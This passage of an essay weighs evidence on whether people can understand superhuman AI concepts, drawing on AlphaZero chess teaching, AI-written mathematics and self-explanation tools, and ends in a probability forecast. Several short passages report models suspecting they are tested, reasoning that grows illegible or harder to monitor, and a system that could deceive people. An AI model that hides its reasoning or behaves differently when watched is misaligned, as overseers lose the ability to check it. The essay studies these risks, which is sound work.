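The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. For each candidate, they collected positions that seemed to involve the concept and turned them into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution. As the student, they chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of these puzzles. They trained the student on some of the puzzles and tested it on the others. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead helped much less. Fifty passes through a small set of the right puzzles brought the student to a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

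The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining *v* from patterns of activity that human grandmasters' games produce in the network, and from patterns that AlphaZero's games produce. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns rebuilt it more accurately, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and about 17 would pass both.

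The novelty filter is the weaker of the two. The candidates came from AlphaZero's games, so patterns from those games may fit the candidates better even when people already know the idea. Grandmasters may also know ideas that they rarely play. The researchers have some separate evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something new. In one late layer, activity varied in 7,857 independent directions across 17,184 positions from human games, and in 8,269 across the same number of positions from AlphaZero's games. The difference is only 5%, and a direction is not the same as a concept.

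### What four grandmasters learned

The researchers tested the surviving concepts on Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all ranked among the top 0.004% of players. Each grandmaster got four puzzles for each of three or four concepts but was not told what the concepts were. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

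| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 with these results. With a standard error of 0.32, the gain would still be more than two and a half standard errors above zero, so it is probably real but less certain than reported.

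The cause of the gain is harder to establish because the study had no control group of grandmasters who practiced without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, which it needed to meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion. It made such a comparison only for the student network. The researchers concede that the first round may have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general, though they think this is less likely with players who search for such moves all the time. A player could also have picked up AlphaZero's general style, such as caring more about space and less about material, without learning the specific concept. That player would still have learned from a machine, but the lesson would be broader and vaguer than the one the study was designed to teach.

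Some of the errors may understate what the grandmasters understood. According to the Schut and colleagues preprint, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments during the last round but then chose a different one, which counted as wrong.

A grandmaster seemed to learn one concept that involves provoking a weakness before carrying out a plan, going from solving none of four puzzles to solving two. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which tempts Black to drive it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move exposes Black's king, so several moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses.

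That plan combines ideas players already know in a new way, as Schut and colleagues say their concepts often do. They also say that they can't label the concepts without oversimplifying them, and that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common. So players understood the concepts mainly in the sense that they could use them.

Another concept, about playing for space while behind in material, didn't transfer to the grandmaster. He found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a similar puzzle afterwards. The researchers think the concept may be inherently difficult or take more examples to teach.

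Some of AlphaZero's play is of little use to people even if they understand it. In one level position, it forced an immediate draw. A grandmaster called this the worst practical choice, because other moves were just as safe and gave a human opponent the chance to go wrong. AlphaZero chooses its moves as if its opponent were as strong as itself, so it gains nothing from complications. It also calculates further than people can, so it can play plans that would be too risky for a person who had learned the idea but couldn't check the details.

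The study is good evidence that people can learn some superhuman concepts, but poor evidence about most of AlphaZero's concepts, because the teachability filter favors those that are easier to understand. The 13 concepts came from the small minority that another network could learn from examples, so the success rate of 8 in 13 applies only to that minority. The other 97.6% probably include vectors that fit a single position and ideas that earlier versions already had. They may also include an unknown number of real concepts that are hard to teach.

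The results also depend on who is being taught. People with no experience learned to tell retinas apart as well as ophthalmologists did. For AlphaZero's concepts, the researchers chose some of the best players in the world, partly because they expected the concepts to be just within such players' reach. Perhaps weaker players could learn them with more help, but the researchers didn't test this. As machines get further ahead, fewer people may be able to follow them, which is different from nobody being able to.

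### Whether people keep what machines discover

A concept that four experts learn in one study may not become part of what people know. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that for this to happen, people must be unlikely to discover the strategy themselves, able to learn it and pass it on, and able to see that it works better. Their experiment with reward networks, in which the best strategy was to accept early losses, met all three conditions by design.

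Each population had five generations of eight players. In the populations that started with machine players, the machines had trained on 1,000 networks in five minutes, while people needed that long for about six networks. Later players saw the scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some might be machines, but not which. In the first generation that could choose, 90% picked a machine. By the last generation, every player's chain of teachers led back to a machine.

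Even so, the strategy died out in six of the 15 populations that started with machines. In the first generation after the machines, people in the 15 populations scored about 405 points more than people in all-human populations, but three generations later the lead was about 229 points.

In a computer simulation of the same process, Brinkmann and colleagues varied how hard the strategy was to discover and to pass on. Machines made a lasting difference only when learners copied the best performers instead of random ones and the strategy was not too hard to pass on. A concept that people can barely learn may therefore disappear even if a few experts master it. The simulation leaves out writing, schools and asking the machine again, all of which would help people keep what they had learned.

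Go provides a test outside the laboratory. Brinkmann and colleagues cite evidence that human players improved significantly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. They also cite work in which the changes to opening moves look less alien in light of the game's history. The improvement is encouraging because people had studied Go for many centuries and still had something to learn. But it doesn't show that players understand why the new moves are good, since they could have memorized some of them, especially in the opening, where similar positions keep coming up.

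Chess players also learned from AlphaZero without any special method, by studying its games and noticing habits such as advancing the pawns at the edge of the board. Players of both games have a strong motive to learn, a clear measure of success and programs they can consult at any time, but few scientific fields have all three.

### 722 manuscripts from a general system

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased frontier model, which, unlike AlphaZero, is a general system. The manuscripts form 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes alternative proofs or consequences. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model was given about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI claims results on about 9% of them.

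Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%. They count at least three results at the level of a Fields Medal. Only 21% are counterexamples. Experts had worked on many of the problems for decades, so the model is superhuman on those problems in a much stronger sense than the retina network.

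Many of the results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 such results, about a third. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues put the share at 42%. The unchecked proofs are more likely to contain errors. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

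### How a verified proof can stay illegible

A Lean proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a program can check each one by applying fixed rules. If the program accepts every step, the conclusion follows from the starting assumptions, whether or not anyone understands the argument.

A proof can show that a claim is true without showing why. For example, the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. One proof starts with *n* = 1, where the claim holds, and then shows that adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, to *n*² gives (*n* + 1)². A computer can check that instantly, and a reader who follows it knows that the claim is true. Another proof uses a square of dots, where each new odd number is an L-shaped border that turns one square into the next larger one. This proof lets people see why the claim is true and gives them an idea they can reuse, for instance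 by asking what kind of border turns one cube into the next.

A verified theorem provides one of the three levels of legibility, because people can read its statement and predict when it applies. It doesn't guarantee the other two, which are describing the proof's main idea and using that idea on another problem.

Mathematicians often understand the statement of an AI-written result at once. In *New Math from OpenAI*, a collection of reactions by the blogger thezvi (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says that a person who had proved one of the results would instantly get a Fields Medal. The result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Earlier work had ruled out zeros only in a region that gets ever thinner, and the new result rules them out in a strip of constant width. Kontorovich could see how important this was before anyone had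 had time to absorb the proof.

Verification also depends on someone checking that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. This check takes far less work than understanding a proof, because the statement is usually much shorter. Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed the match for the October results.

The gap between trusting a result and understanding it predates AI. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* reported that Axiom Math had produced a machine-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. The original proof spans tens of thousands of pages, and no single person had ever fully understood it. But mathematicians wrote it, and presumably each understood their own part. A proof can therefore be too long for anyone to grasp as a whole even if it contains no concepts alien to humans.

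Formal proofs are also getting faster to produce. Anthropic needed 11 days in September to produce a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November it could do the same work in 30 hours. People haven't become faster readers at the same rate, so the number of results they can trust but not understand is likely to grow.

### What mathematicians say they understand

Mathematicians were worried about understanding before the October release. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In response, 28 Fields Medalists warned in an open letter that AI companies using open problems to test their models could close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, new questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed the letter.

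Two months later, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported on a London meeting of leading mathematicians and described AI labs' papers as almost impenetrable to people. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, told the meeting that the labs were doing only one part of the job.

The Navier–Stokes proof shows that people can have reason to trust a result without understanding why it holds. Mathematicians knew the result was worth studying because OpenAI had supplied a Lean proof with it. But a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs. Until someone resolves the mismatch, a mathematician who studies the paper may be studying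 an argument that no computer has checked. Yamashita's regression raised a similar difficulty, because the network might not use the differences between retinas that the regression explained.

Physicists have made the clearest statement about whether people understand AI-written mathematics. On October 26, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, rests on a consistent mathematical foundation. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists examined the proof and declared itself satisfied on November 10. They had checked that the Lean proof, about a million lines of code, addresses the right problem. But they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary mathematical language. The committee hasn't published that version,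 so nobody else can try to understand it.

Even that proof isn't wholly alien, since it builds on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that Balaban's program had no obvious obstacle, only great complexity, and that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the machine's advantage in this case was its ability to sustain a long effort, and people can understand the ideas if they put in the time.

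A proof can be hard to read because it is very long, badly written, or based on concepts that people don't have. The first two reasons clearly apply to the October papers. Many run to more than 100 pages, and OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases. The manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis was edited for readability, so comparing how quickly mathematicians absorb it and the unedited papers would show how much good writing helps. So far, nobody has identified a concept in these papers that specialists tried hard to learn and couldn't.

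These mathematicians' lack of understanding so far is almost no evidence either way, because they have had only a few weeks. Researchers took three years to identify the first differences between male and female retinas.

Effort is a smaller obstacle here than for the millions of features inside a language model. If we guess that a specialist needs three months to understand each result, all 372 would take 93 person-years, or less than three working days for each of the 8,000 people who signed the letter. But any one topic has far fewer specialists than that, and OpenAI keeps announcing new results.

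Incentives may matter more than hours, because mathematicians get credit for proving something first, while the rewards for explaining a machine's proof are less established. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish their own milestone result while rumors of an AI proof circulated. OpenAI does say it will fund workshops on understanding the major results.

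In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gives a practical reason to make the effort. He has no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in all 372 results if they understood them. He says people could also leave both the understanding and the applying to AI. The results would then be useful without people understanding them, like AlphaFold's predictions.

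The manuscripts are also only the model's output. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families, and Leech and colleagues complain that even these are compressed. Mathematicians could understand every proof and still not know how the model chose its approach, or why it failed on the other 3,600 or so problems. The concepts that make it good at finding proofs may be harder to learn than anything in the proofs.

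### Comparing the three classes

The table rates games and mathematics on whether they are closer than narrow predictors to the case people want to forecast, a general system that outperforms experts.

| | Narrow predictors | Game players | AI-written mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | One known label | Winning, which is also a single known goal. **No closer** | A stated theorem that a computer can check, but no label for the ideas in the proof. **Somewhat closer** |
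| Vocabulary | Rich in some fields and poor in others; most of these models learned no human words | Rich, but the program learned without human games or text. **Somewhat closer** | Very rich and precise, and the model writes in it. **Closer** |
| Explainers | Small research groups; the model can't help | Highly motivated experts; the program shows good moves but can't explain them. **Somewhat closer** | Thousands of experts; the model writes out its argument, often badly. **Closer** |
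| Level of capability | Usually better than people who never tried | Better than people who practiced all their lives. **Closer** | Solves some problems that experts failed to solve for decades, and fails on most. **Closer** |

Mathematics is the closest comparison overall, but it has the shortest record, and nobody has yet measured understanding there as the chess study did. Researchers could copy that study's design by picking a new proof technique from the manuscripts, giving some mathematicians the paper and others only the theorem, and comparing how well the two groups do on new problems where the technique should help.

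Mathematics may still be easier to understand than other things a superhuman system might produce, because each proof has an exact statement and a reader can check any line of it. A superhuman business plan or research strategy would have neither advantage.

A forecaster should be somewhat more pessimistic about people understanding most of a general system's concepts if the system is superhuman, because experts have already found the easy concepts. That isn't a reason to be more pessimistic about people learning at least one superhuman concept, since the grandmasters probably did.

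## Turning the differences into a forecast

A forecast requires estimating whether each of seven differences between narrow predictors and superhuman general systems makes the general systems' concepts easier or harder to understand, and by how much. The differences are the target, the vocabulary, training on human text, the effort of motivated experts, automated and self-explanation, developers' incentives, and the level of capability. The effect of self-explanation is the hardest to estimate because retina and aftershock networks cannot describe themselves.

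### How reliable self-descriptions are

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to train two copies of a language model to put its internal activity into English. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activity *h* from one layer and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild *h* from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for small reconstruction errors. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activity and 1 means a perfect reconstruction, the pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

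The descriptions can reveal things the model hasn't written yet. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit, and the line then ended in "rabbit". The researchers replaced the words about rabbits in the description with words about mice, reconstructed the model's activity from each version, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's actual activity. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

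But training rewards a description for helping the reconstructor, whether or not the description is true. Given a text about a dynasty, the verbalizer might name a king the text never mentions. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that such false claims don't become rarer with more training.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can identify a state without explaining what it does, much as a passport number identifies a person. For example, some descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested. The signal weakened when researchers made the prompts more realistic, but this would also happen if the signal only tracked how artificial a prompt looks.

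*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested one publicly released pair, using its reconstructor as the judge. The judge ranked the right description above descriptions of other activity in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed only by a single false claim, it ranked the right description higher just 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, this could be luck. The false claims were also about the conversation itself, so a person could check them by rereading it, which isn't possible for claims about an unfamiliar concept.

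A model's stated confidence doesn't help either. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) had four models that describe another model's activity try to recover a secret word trained into that other model. Asking for a confidence rating gave no useful signal for any of the four. Scoring each possible word worked best, but that requires a list of possible answers, which nobody has for an unknown concept. Without a list, the best guide was how often 20 answers agreed, but a model that makes the same mistake every time would pass that check.

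Better training may not solve this problem, because the training labels can be wrong. The models in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* learned to describe features from descriptions that an automated pipeline had written. If the pipeline gets an unfamiliar concept wrong, the model learns the mistake.

Self-descriptions therefore capture the general theme of a model's activity fairly well and the details poorly. This supports the forecast that people will learn some superhuman concept more than it supports the other two forecasts.

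### Reasoning that people can read

Rewarding only final answers may make a model's reasoning hard to read. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* evaluated 14 models and found that several, including DeepSeek's R1, mixed nonsense phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. The reasoning became less readable on harder questions, and accuracy fell sharply when a model had only the readable parts. But across repeated answers to the same question, unreadable reasoning showed no real correlation with performance, so developers might be able to keep reasoning readable with little loss in performance.

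Whether they will is less clear. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, although the company considers the model better aligned. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activity through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written words. Several safety experts feared that other companies would take the technique further until nobody could read the reasoning steps.

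In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether stronger models write less helpful reasoning. They gave partial reasoning from 12 open models to two much smaller models and checked whether the small models could finish the problems. Across 84,396 pieces of reasoning, more accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model ranked 11th of 12 for helpfulness, and Kimi-K2, which was third for accuracy, ranked first.

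That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The rank correlation between the 12 models' overall accuracy and their helpfulness is only about −0.17, which is too small to distinguish from zero with so few models. Also, the readers were small language models, and people may need different steps.

Some evidence points the other way. Besides the gains Madsen and colleagues reported for models built around named concepts, *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) found that larger models that handle images and text started out closer to people's judgments of similarity. Neither result shows what happens once models surpass people.

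The type of training also seems to matter. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that training on human examples and preferences made models' concepts more like people's, while training with rewards for checkable answers had a smaller effect. The comparison covered only a few models.

### The seven differences

The sizes in this table are judgments, expressed as shifts in log-odds, where +0.7 roughly doubles the odds of understanding.

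| Difference | Probable sign | Rough size | Main evidence | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No single target | Negative | −0.3, or −1.0 where nobody can check the output | A label let researchers test explanations of the aftershock network | People understand label-free networks better on the same data |
| Missing vocabulary | Negative | −0.7 for concepts with no anchor | Most successful explanations used existing names | People learn unanchored concepts as easily as others |
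| Training on human text | Positive | +0.5, less for skills built by practice | Some activity inside language models connects to words | That activity shrinks as models learn more by trial and error |
| Motivated experts | Negative for most concepts, positive for important ones | −1.0 or +0.5 | Millions of features would compete for attention | Cheap labels that hold up in experiments |
| Automated and self-explanation | Probably positive | +0.7, but anywhere from −1 to +2 | Descriptions get themes right and details wrong | Explanations that mislead people more than they help |
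| Incentives | Slightly negative | −0.3 | Rewarding answers alone can produce unreadable reasoning | Developers reward models for teaching people |
| Capability | Negative | −0.5 | Experts have already found the easy concepts | Stronger models turn out to be better teachers |

The differences can also affect one another. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that models can now justify their actions in English, which could help experts learn more with the same effort if the justifications are accurate.

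### A worked example

This illustrative example uses only some of the differences. It assumes researchers have a 0.6 chance of explaining a narrow case, matching the three of five cases in which they named at least one real cue. This gives odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and log-odds of 0.41.

1. For an open-ended target, subtract 1.0. This is the large value from the table, for output that nobody can easily check.
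2. For missing anchors, subtract 0.7. The log-odds are now −1.29, and the chance is about 0.21.
3. For language and self-explanation together, add 1.2. The log-odds rise to −0.09, and the chance is about 0.48.

The chance depends mostly on the last number, the combined shift from language and self-explanation. If the two add nothing, the chance stays at 0.21. If self-explanation does more harm than language does good, for a combined shift of −0.5, it falls to 0.14. At +2.5, the top of the table's range, it rises to 0.77. Changing the target shift by half a point in either direction has less effect and keeps the chance between 0.36 and 0.60.

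Because none of the narrow predictors learned from human text or could explain itself, they are evidence only for the starting point, not for that last number. Someone who ignored them and started at 0.5 would end at 0.38 instead of 0.48.

Adding the shifts also assumes that they are independent, which may not be true. Language helps most with concepts that people already have words for, so it may help least with the unanchored concepts in step 2. If the last shift were only half as large for those concepts, the answer would be 0.33.

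### Three forecasts, three answers

The 0.48 is the chance that one serious attempt succeeds. The three forecasts about superhuman concepts need different adjustments.

People need only one successful attempt to learn *some* superhuman concept. Even if each attempt has a 0.21 chance of success, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.79¹⁰, or about 0.91. The probability is lower if the attempts fail for the same reason, but the experiment with AlphaZero and the chess grandmasters suggests that people have already succeeded once.

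For *most* concepts, the table's −1.0 for scarce attention applies and lowers 0.48 to 0.25. This is the expected share of concepts that people would understand, not the chance that they understand more than half. The chance that they understand at least half can't be above 50%, because a higher chance would raise the expected share above 25%.

For *the one that matters*, people would try harder, so this example adds 0.5. It then subtracts 0.7 because decisions in which a system beats people probably draw on what people don't understand. The result is 0.43.

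| Forecast | Language and self-explanation add 0 | Add 1.2 | Add 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some concept, in ten attempts | 0.91 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Most concepts (expected share) | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| The one that matters | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.73 |

Optimists and pessimists who disagree about self-explanation should therefore still agree about the first forecast. Their disagreement matters for the other two.

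### When a decision depends on many concepts

A superhuman plan might rely on 20 concepts at once. If people understand each one with probability 0.95, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that they understand all 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Small changes in the chance for each concept matter a lot. At 0.90 the result is 0.12, and at 0.99 it is 0.82.

The concepts' outcomes are probably not independent, though, because a good teaching method would help with many concepts and a deceptive system could mislead people about all of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a method works for every concept, and that otherwise each concept succeeds independently with probability 0.9. Each concept still has a 0.95 chance overall, but the chance that all 20 succeed rises to about 0.56. If a single common cause determined every outcome, that chance would be 0.95.

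Dependence can also lower the result. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* uses the example of drawing two aces from a deck. After the first ace, only three of the remaining 51 cards are aces, so the second is less likely. Similarly, suppose a superhuman plan's advantage always came from exactly one concept that people can't learn, equally likely to be any of the 20. Each concept would still be understandable with probability 0.95, but people would never understand all 20.

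People also tend to multiply the wrong numbers. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes Yudkowsky's criticism of Nate Silver, an election forecaster who estimated Donald Trump's chance of becoming the Republican nominee in stages. Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably failed to imagine how his view of Trump would change if Trump won the early stages. Similarly, people who have understood 19 concepts in a plan probably have a good teacher, so their chance of understanding the 20th should be higher than their chance of understanding the first was. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* explains that people who are unwilling to give high probabilities to individual stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

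jefftk, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, defends the method. Yudkowsky had criticized his estimate of whether cryonics (preserving people at low temperatures in the hope of reviving them) would work. He replies that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier stages, as Yudkowsky recommends, and that working in stages is probably a good approach in general. They agree about the math, but not about how well people can imagine the earlier successes.

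### Whether to give numbers at all

Nobody measured the −1.0 or the +1.2, so the second decimal place in 0.48 is falsely precise. A forecaster who uses this model should report the range of 0.14 to 0.77 along with the central estimate.

But replacing the numbers with words would lose information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues analyzed 888,328 geopolitical forecasts in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018) and found that rounding them into categories like those in ordinary language consistently made them less accurate. Barbara Mellers, who worked on the study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real", but that words and coarse scales discard the beliefs of the best forecasters.

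That evidence comes from questions whose answers became known, so researchers could score the forecasts. Nobody can yet score a forecast about superhuman concepts, and the question may also be unusual. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, note that many people doubt that anyone can assign a probability to a unique event. One reply is that whether an event looks unique depends on the class one puts it in, which brings back the problem of choosing a reference class. The study by Friedman and colleagues therefore supports using numbers, but it doesn't show that these particular numbers are reliable.

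The opposite objection is that refusing to give numbers hides disagreement. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff described its chances as "fair". According to an account cited by Friedman and colleagues, General Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he hadn't insisted on figures, because others had misunderstood the word. Likewise, two people could agree that superhuman concepts will be "partly understandable" while one means 0.14 and the other 0.77. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) recommends tournaments partly because they force people to replace vague predictions with numbers.

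Giving each difference its own number also shows where people disagree. If two people both accept the −1.0 and the −0.7, but one gives self-explanation +2 and the other gives it −1, they should test self-explanation instead of debating the retina example.

### Observations that would move the forecast

New evidence can be measured on the same log-odds scale. A result that is three times as likely if people can generally learn superhuman concepts as if they can't adds about 1.1.

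The most informative result would come from a controlled study that teaches experts concepts from a general model. *Tool and Trainer* (2025) offers a design. At a large teaching hospital in China, researchers separately randomized whether people had a predictive AI during training and whether they had it while diagnosing cancer. Comparing people who had the AI only during training with a group that studied the same cases with an instructor shows what the AI taught them. A second experiment gave trainees the AI's prediction but withheld six measured features, which could show whether people learn from the explanation or just from the answer.

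The forecast that superhuman AI concepts will be understandable should rise if experts taught by a general model do better than a group that only practiced the same cases, and fall if motivated experts gain nothing from good lessons.

Other results would help too:

- A feature predicts new data, appears in separately trained networks, and still resists automated labels, self-descriptions and specialists. This would lower the forecast, because it would be the first well-documented unanchored concept. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones, so they are a natural way to look for such a feature.
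- Descriptions of a model's activity beat rivals with one false claim 90% of the time instead of 60%. This would raise the forecast, especially if people did the judging. No improvement as the tools get better would lower it.
- Researchers hide a known concept from an explanation method, and the method recovers it. This would raise the forecast a little. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested its method on known traits because nobody has an answer key for new discoveries. A concept that people once found, however, may be easier than one they never did.
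- A stronger model teaches people less than a weaker one from the same family, although both solve the test problems. This would lower the forecast, and the opposite result would raise it.
- Companies move more reasoning out of written words. This would lower the forecast. Kokotajlo wants OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for reasoning that people can monitor, and widespread adoption of one would raise it.
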